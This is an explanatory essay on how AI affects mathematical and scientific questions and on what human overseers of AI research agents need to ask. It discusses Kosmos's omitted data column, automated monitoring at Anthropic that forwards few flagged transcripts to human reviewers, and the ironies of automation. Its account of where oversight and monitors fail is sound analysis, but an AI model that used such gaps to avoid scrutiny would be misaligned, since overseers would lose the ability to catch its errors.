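Gowers tells a more directly relevant story from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, unaware that Euler had proved that case two centuries earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and found a pattern that holds for all powers. He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later came across difference sequences in his studies, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

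Gowers tells the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. It also shows that a learner can benefit from a problem long after someone else has solved it. A problem that AI has solved may therefore no longer lead to a publication or a doctorate but still be useful for learning. But few people will spend months on a problem when they know they can look up the answer immediately.

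### A frontier that keeps expanding

A month after the thread, Tao sounded more hopeful. Tao (2026) wrote in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology, that most problems at the current frontier of mathematics remain unsolved, even with massive computation. He added that the frontiers "will always continue to expand" because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to their difficulty. At Harvard in November, he called the future of mathematics "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

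This is consistent with the September warning. Tao had already granted that the number of problems is infinite, and having more problems does not mean having more good ones. The lecture slides also describe further blind optimisation of problem solving as actively harmful, and Tao's summary of the talk presents the brighter future as a vision that depends on using AI to sustain the mathematical community.

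The two statements are in some tension, however. In September, Tao saw no clear boundary between the problems that AI can solve and those it cannot. If most frontier problems remain unsolved after massive computation, that is evidence of where the boundary lies, at least when people know what the machines have tried. The longer a problem remains unsolved, the more reason mathematicians have to think that it needs a new idea. Infinite difficulty also doesn't guarantee good questions, since a problem can be too hard for any machine and still be as dull as a distant digit of pi.

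The supply of good problems shrinks if AI solves them faster than new ones replace them. Suppose mathematicians solve 100 good problems a year and understand all the solutions, and each solution they understand suggests two new good problems. The supply grows by 100 a year. Now suppose AI solves 1,000 a year, but people can understand only 150 of the solutions. Those 150 suggest 300 new problems, so the supply shrinks by 700 a year.

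The numbers are invented, but they show that Tao's warning depends on digestion lagging far behind solving, as he expects it to. "Non-renewable" may also be too strong, because the 850 undigested proofs in this example still exist, and anyone who eventually works through them could find another 1,700 problems. The loss would be permanent only if nobody did, or if the proofs contained no ideas worth finding.

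OpenAI provided a large test on October 6, when it released a set of mathematical results on the advice of a group including Gowers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 major results in the release, and Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, counts more than 700 papers. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can approximate the solution even slightly better than a standard technique does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof for much of her career.

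Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the one for her conjecture so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she described its central construction, a new type of code, as "alien craziness". This is the kind of answer that Tao worries about. But within a day, Moshkovitz also had a new question, which was whether a proof exists that uses a more natural code. She could ask it because she already knew the subject well. A student starting now might not see what was unnatural about the AI's proof.

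Others think more highly of the AI systems' work. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond impressive calculation. Calegari thinks that OpenAI's papers contain some tremendous ideas, although he also calls the papers atrociously written and says that some are wrong. If they are right about the ideas, the undigested proofs are worth working to understand and should lead to new questions.

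Calegari also doubts that solving a field's listed problems would finish the field. He says the October release made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. He argues that even a complete solution would not have solved number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry. The example suits his argument because chemists understood the table and could use it to ask about gaps and regularities. A table that correctly predicted every reaction but had no visible order would have been just as useful for getting answers, but it would have helped chemists much less in finding questions.

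### Evidence from other sciences

Mathematicians have not used these systems long enough for anyone to measure the effect on their questions. Other sciences have used AI for longer, mostly to analyse data. In the largest study of what scientists in those fields work on, published in Nature in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. The table gives their main results. The first two rows compare scientists who used AI with those who did not, and the last two compare AI papers with other papers.

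| Measure | Difference associated with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Range of topics studied | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among scientists | 22% lower |

Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million papers had used AI. On papers that experts had labelled, the model achieved an F1 score of 0.875, which combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model flagged. If the two shares were equal, about one in eight flagged papers would be a mistake, and the model would miss about one in eight AI papers. A paper that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract would count as not having used it.

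To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped papers by similarity of meaning, much as Tang and Yang mapped research ideas, and compared how much of the map samples of AI papers and other papers covered. To measure engagement, they checked how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. Follow-up papers refer more to the original paper and less to one another when the original is an AI paper.

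The study can't establish that AI caused these differences, because scientists chose whether to use it. Those who did may already have been more productive, better funded or more willing to follow a popular topic. The differences in output are so large that they probably come partly from who adopted AI. AI methods also spread first through fields with plenty of data, so AI papers would cluster there even if no scientist had changed topic because of AI.

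The measure of breadth also has limits. Two papers that describe a neural network may be rated as similar because they share technical vocabulary, even if one is about earthquakes and the other about tumours. And a narrower sample doesn't mean that science as a whole covers fewer topics. If AI does let scientists write three times as many papers, their combined work could cover more topics, even if any thousand of those papers covered slightly fewer. Most scientists in Google's survey thought that AI had made research in their field broader.

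Hao and colleagues also measured topics, whereas Tao is concerned with questions. Their results fit a problem in which good questions remain available but fewer scientists work on them, and do not show that any field has run out of good questions.

### The drift toward questions that machines can score

Hao and colleagues suggest that scientists who use AI move toward the areas with the most data. *Agentic AI Scientists* offers an explanation. AI methods need a number to optimise, such as an error rate, and often a lot of data in a convenient format. A scientist with a powerful AI tool therefore has a reason to look for questions that come with both. The paper compares this with the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest, and eventually believes that the rest does not exist.

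The paper's main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would replace the liquid through which ions travel in today's batteries. A good one must conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and be possible to manufacture in large quantities. Whether it can be recycled and how it affects the environment may also matter. No single quantity that is easy to compute covers all of this.

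A team that starts from its software will probably ask which material has the highest conductivity, because it can give the program that target and rank the results. A team that starts from the battery would first ask what limits solid batteries. If the answer is manufacturing, a material that conducts twice as well may not help. Both teams could use the same software, but the first has let it influence the question. Economists call the first approach technology-push and the second demand-pull. The paper describes the current use of AI in science as almost entirely technology-push.

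The example explains how researchers could drift toward measurable questions, but the paper doesn't show that battery researchers have neglected manufacturing. Scientists also preferred measurable questions long before AI, often for good reasons. Such questions are easier to answer, and progress on conductivity may be useful while others work on manufacturing. The drift does harm if it leaves too few people asking questions that are harder to measure, which depends on how funders and employers respond.

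Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, gives a reason to think institutions will add to the pressure. Computing hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, so an institution that has bought it will want to use it intensively. This favors questions that keep the machines busy over those that require a long apprenticeship or slow fieldwork. Jeannot expects that scientists' approaches may become more uniform, as manufactured goods did, but offers no data. If scientists also let AI agents propose their projects, the agents' narrow range of ideas would make approaches more uniform still.

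Tao explains the AI companies' interest in mathematics in much the same way. Computers can check proofs, producing them takes no laboratory, and a large, high-quality literature is available for training. The companies therefore put mathematics ahead of subjects that lack one of these advantages. On this account, the fields where answers are hardest to score will keep their open questions longest, but attracting people to work on those questions may also be hardest.

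## What overseers of AI research agents need to be able to ask

People who supervise AI research agents (systems that carry out several steps of research with little human direction) need to ask good questions even if machines choose what to investigate. An agent may work for hours and deliver a long, fluent report full of references, which the overseer must decide whether to believe. Careful reading helps less than one might expect, because the report describes what the agent did and the worst mistakes are often omissions.

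### Where oversight depends on questions

The first question an overseer asks sets the AI's task. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system of the same name that receives an open-ended objective and a dataset. It spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and generating hypotheses, then writes up its findings. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* describes a project whose objective was to understand why some neurons are vulnerable in ageing, using data on gene activity in brain cells from young and old mice. Kosmos found that a group of genes called flippases become less active with age in the neurons where tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, first builds up. If the team had asked only which genes become more active with age, it could have received a correct answer and missed this finding.

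The overseer also has to ask what result would count against a conclusion. Kosmos proposed that neurons with less flippase activity may display an "eat me" signal on their surface, which leads the brain's immune cells to destroy them. Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos, looked for the same decline in brain cells from people with Alzheimer's disease and found it. If the flippase genes had been as active in those cells as in healthy ones, the explanation would have looked much weaker. But the test covered only the first step, because data on gene activity cannot show whether immune cells destroy the neurons. An overseer who asks only whether anyone has confirmed the finding may not notice that this later step is still a guess.

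An agent's assumptions can be harder to see. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its researchers reported in Nature that it had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. They corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned the materials. Critics argued that many were known compounds in which different metals share the same positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had treated each metal as having its own positions, which made the compounds look new. Chemists who knew how often metals mix this way thought to ask about it.

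Finally, somebody has to decide what to pursue next. In September 2026, Bassi reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers had set about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database. The agents, working mostly on their own, found a system of enzymes that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's experts do not know what it does. Finding out could take months of laboratory work, and the system may turn out to be useless. Zitnik would leave such choices to scientists and have AI keep a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. This record would help an overseer see which ideas have already failed, but it would not show which remaining ideas deserve the next experiment.

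Asking these questions takes some of the same skills as formulating questions in ordinary research. Setting the task and deciding what to do next involve choosing a question, and spotting an omission requires noticing that something needs explaining. An overseer who has lost those skills, or never acquired them, will also be worse at oversight.

### The column that Kosmos ignored

张 describes a Stanford geneticist's experience with Kosmos that shows how an omission can escape notice. Kosmos left out the column that separated two kinds of DNA region, and it found a new feature of cancer cells only after the geneticist corrected the mistake.

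An analysis can ignore a column like this and still be free of errors in the usual sense. Suppose cancer raises some measurement by 10 units in one kind of region and lowers it by 10 in the other, and the two kinds are equally common. The average change over all regions is zero. An agent that reports no change has calculated correctly, its code runs without a warning, and another agent that repeats the analysis will get the same result. To find the problem, someone has to ask whether the two kinds of region behave differently. A geneticist has reason to ask this, but most other people would see the column as just another label.

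The case also counts in favour of Kosmos, which found the feature once it was looking in the right place. 张 does not say how the geneticist noticed the omission or how long this took. A single case in a news article also cannot show how often such omissions happen.

The Kosmos paper gives overseers a rough idea of how often to expect inaccurate statements. Independent scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements they checked in Kosmos's reports to be accurate. Statements based directly on data analysis or the literature were accurate more often than this, but only about 58 percent of those that combined or interpreted findings were accurate. Interpretations are also the hardest to check by rerunning code or looking up a reference.

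Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, show the value of a good question. They had Kosmos work on three problems in radiation biology and checked each result against a simple comparison. They asked whether Kosmos's genes did better than genes picked at random, because many genes become more or less active together, so even an unremarkable group may appear to predict something.

One hypothesis was that cells better able to repair DNA would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The proposed genes did no better than random ones. For another hypothesis, about breast cancer cells, one of the two proposed genes stood out clearly from random genes. The last was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment, and the evidence for it was uncertain. Kosmos had therefore produced one well-supported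 finding, one plausible one and one false one, though three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate. Asking "compared with what?" separated the three hypotheses and did not require finding a better one. Scientists can learn to ask this question of almost any result.

### How many faults get through

An invented example shows how much an overseer's choice of questions matters. Suppose an AI research agent produces 20 reports. Each rests on 10 assumptions, one of which is faulty, and the overseer always recognises the faulty one when they probe it. The table shows the average results.

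| What the overseer probes in each report | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assumptions at random | 12 | 8 |
| 3 assumptions at random | 6 | 14 |
| 3 of the 5 assumptions that could plausibly be wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Only the assumptions that the AI lists, if its list always omits the faulty one | 0 | 20 |

An overseer who probes 6 of the 10 assumptions at random has a 60 percent chance of finding the fault in each report, so about 8 of the 20 faults get through. With only 3 probes per report, about 14 get through. But an overseer who knows the subject well enough to rule out 5 harmless assumptions has the same 60 percent chance after probing only 3 of the remaining 5.

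The overseer who relies on the AI's list does worst, however thoroughly they check it. A list that always omits the faulty assumption is an extreme case. If it omitted the fault in half of the reports, an overseer who checked everything on it would miss 10 faults. But such omissions may be common, because an agent is unlikely to list an assumption it has not identified. Kosmos would probably not have listed "the two kinds of DNA region behave alike" among its assumptions, since it had ignored the column that distinguished them.

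The example overstates how many faults overseers would find, because in practice someone can ask about the right assumption and accept a bad answer. If a probe reveals the fault only half the time, the overseer who makes six probes finds 6 faults instead of 12 and misses 14. Real reports also don't come with a count of their assumptions, so an overseer cannot know what share he or she has probed.

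### The hardest judgements and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervisors of automated systems tend to be badly prepared for this work. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who is supposed to notice when the system goes wrong, diagnose the fault and take over.

These are the hardest parts of the job. When an operator has to intervene, something unusual is probably happening, so intervening takes more skill than normal running does. But people forget knowledge they rarely use. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by trying to control it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without such practice gives them little they can apply. Automation takes away the routine work that used to provide this practice, so it leaves supervisors poorly prepared to intervene.

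Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who has just approved 19 good reports may likewise read the twentieth without taking it in, and a form asking them to confirm that the assumptions are reasonable would help no more than the operators' logs.

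Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable. If the company did not trust human judgement to make the decision, it is unclear why it should trust that judgement to overrule the computer.

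For science, "impossible" is too strong, because people can often check an answer that they could not have found. Nusrat and Nusrat did not need to understand p53 better than Kosmos did to compare its genes with random ones. But an overseer has to think of such a check before using it, so practice is still needed. Bainbridge suggested that the computer should use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. In research, this might mean having an agent use a simpler statistical model than it could, or stop for questions before it builds on a result. Both would give up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

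Human oversight of AI research may look safer than it is because current overseers learned by doing research themselves. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the automated plants of the time, which were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators that later generations would not have. The microbiologist José Penadés described an unpublished problem about antibiotic resistance to Google's AI co-scientist, which returned five possible explanations. Google DeepMind notes that his team had spent most of a decade working out the answer. That experience allowed Penadés to judge the list, but a student who had only ever read such lists might find all five equally convincing.

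Better agents make this problem worse. An overseer gets plenty of practice at finding faults when half of an agent's reports are faulty, but may not see a faulty report for months when only one in a thousand is. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. For industrial plants, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so the training should cover general strategies instead of fixed responses. A research group could similarly train its members on reports with planted faults. The title of Strauch (2017), *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, indicates that the difficulty remained 34 years after Bainbridge's paper.

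Scientists have an advantage over pilots and plant operators because they seldom have to respond within seconds. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Whether this helps depends on how much work each overseer has to get through.

### How much research AI now leads

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

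"Led" here means level 4 or above on a scale Anthropic used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development"). The scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work that AI does entirely on its own. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work and did not reach level 5 on anything Anthropic measured. AI took part as a collaborator or in a larger role in more than 90 percent of the work.

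To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The estimate therefore depends partly on an AI system's judgment of how much AI does. It also doesn't measure how well people supervised the work, since a level 4 task counts the same whether the supervisor asked probing questions or paid little attention.

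People still had a part in all the work that Anthropic measured, but in a growing share of it their part was to give instructions and judge the results. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still set the direction of the work and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If that work included one report a week for each worker replaced, an overseer with a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes for each report at 10,000 workers and less than two and a half minutes at 100,000. With so little time, overseers of research would lose much of their advantage over pilots.

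Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how few cases may reach a person. Automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, IT之家 reports, and pass the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers, or about one in 2,000. These systems look for actions that might be dangerous and might not flag a mistaken assumption in an experiment, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's research goes unchecked. But similar filtering would be an obvious way to cope with too many research reports, and overseers would then see only those an automated system had flagged as questionable.

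### How well people question AI-produced research

There is almost no direct evidence on what overseers of AI research agents need to be able to ask. A good experiment, which nobody seems to have done, would give scientists AI-written reports with known faults, record what they ask, and count how many faults they find. It could compare specialists with outsiders, and people who learned their field before AI agents with people who learned it alongside them.

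The closest study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), measures something simpler. Students and staff at a German institute answered questionnaires in three rounds over six months, with 21 to 36 people in each round. They also worked on four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. They could consult ChatGPT, and those who did were asked whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

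Accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest problem to 81, 67 and finally 48 percent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence that the solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than their actual accuracy. They were about 14 points less confident that they could prove it correct than that it was correct, so they had some sense that their ability to check was limited, but they still trusted the answer too much.

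This is weak evidence about oversight. The groups were so small that the fall from 81 to 48 percent represents only about half a dozen people. Everyone was free to use AI, so the study cannot show whether people working alone would have been as overconfident about a hard problem. Judging whether a mathematical answer is right also differs from finding the missing column in an analysis. Still, the result suggests that an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to which reports need questioning. Similarly, the French pupils who used ChatGPT for science problems rarely asked a further question, even when its answer was unsatisfactory.

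### Whether machines can do the asking

One reply is that AI can suggest the overseer's questions. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, objects that most AI tools for science need a person to tell them what to investigate. Its system AutoDiscovery explores a dataset without a research question. It looks for results with a large Bayesian surprise, meaning that they would greatly change a language model's beliefs. A system like this might have tried the column that Kosmos ignored, simply because the column was in the dataset. AI can also list questions to ask about a report, and its list will often be longer and better than a tired overseer's.

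An overseer with such a list still has to ask what is missing from it. One practical way is to request a complete inventory instead of a selection. If the geneticist had told Kosmos to list every column and how it had used each one, the ignored column would have appeared as "not used". The overseer could make that request without knowing which column mattered, but would still need some genetics to recognise the entry as a problem. An inventory also cannot include a variable that nobody measured. Relying on suggested questions may also make an overseer worse at thinking of others, since, as Bainbridge observed, an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in working things out.

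Another reply is that separate AI systems can question each other. *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?* (Jones, 2025) describes systems in which several chatbots imitate the discussions of a research group. One of these systems, Stanford University's Virtual Lab, includes an agent assigned to criticise the others. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* reports that an automated reviewer at Anthropic would have caught roughly a third of the problems that human reviewers had missed. That is a useful gain, but about two thirds of those problems would still have got past both the human and automated reviewers.

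A second reviewer helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the invented example, the overseer who probed six assumptions missed 8 of 20 faults. A second reviewer who also misses 40 percent of faults, but independently of the first, would catch all but about 3 of those 8. One who misses exactly the same faults would catch none of them. AI systems trained on much the same text may be closer to the second case. In Gu and colleagues' study of research taste, two of the AI raters had almost the same preferences, although shared preferences do not prove shared errors.

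People still have to ask what all the systems take for granted. They can make this easier to answer by giving the reviewing system different information, such as the raw data without the first system's report, or by bringing in a scientist from a neighbouring field. Overseers also have to settle disagreements between agents. Two agents might disagree over whether to analyse two kinds of DNA region separately, because combining them could be inappropriate but separating them would make the samples too small. Both objections are reasonable, so the overseer has to know what the analysis is for in order to decide.

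Formal proof goes further than either of these because it makes some questions unnecessary. Once Lean has checked a proof, nobody needs to ask whether a step on page 400 is valid. The overseer still has to ask whether the theorem is the one people wanted, as the mathematicians who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did. Experts can agree in advance on a formal statement of a famous problem, but an agent working on a new problem may write both the statement and the proof, leaving no agreed version to compare the statement with.

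A formal statement can contain errors that a casual reader will miss. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 minus 5 as 0, and a formula that looks like ordinary subtraction may mean something else. A theorem can also be true because nothing can satisfy its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. The proof checker does not test for this, but an overseer can catch it with a simple request for an example to which the theorem applies.

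Outside mathematics, a proof covers even less of what an overseer needs to know. An agent might prove that, in a mathematical model of the kidneys, a drug leaves the body within a day. The overseer would not have to check the algebra, but would still need to ask whether the model describes the patients who will take the drug, some of whom may have kidney disease.
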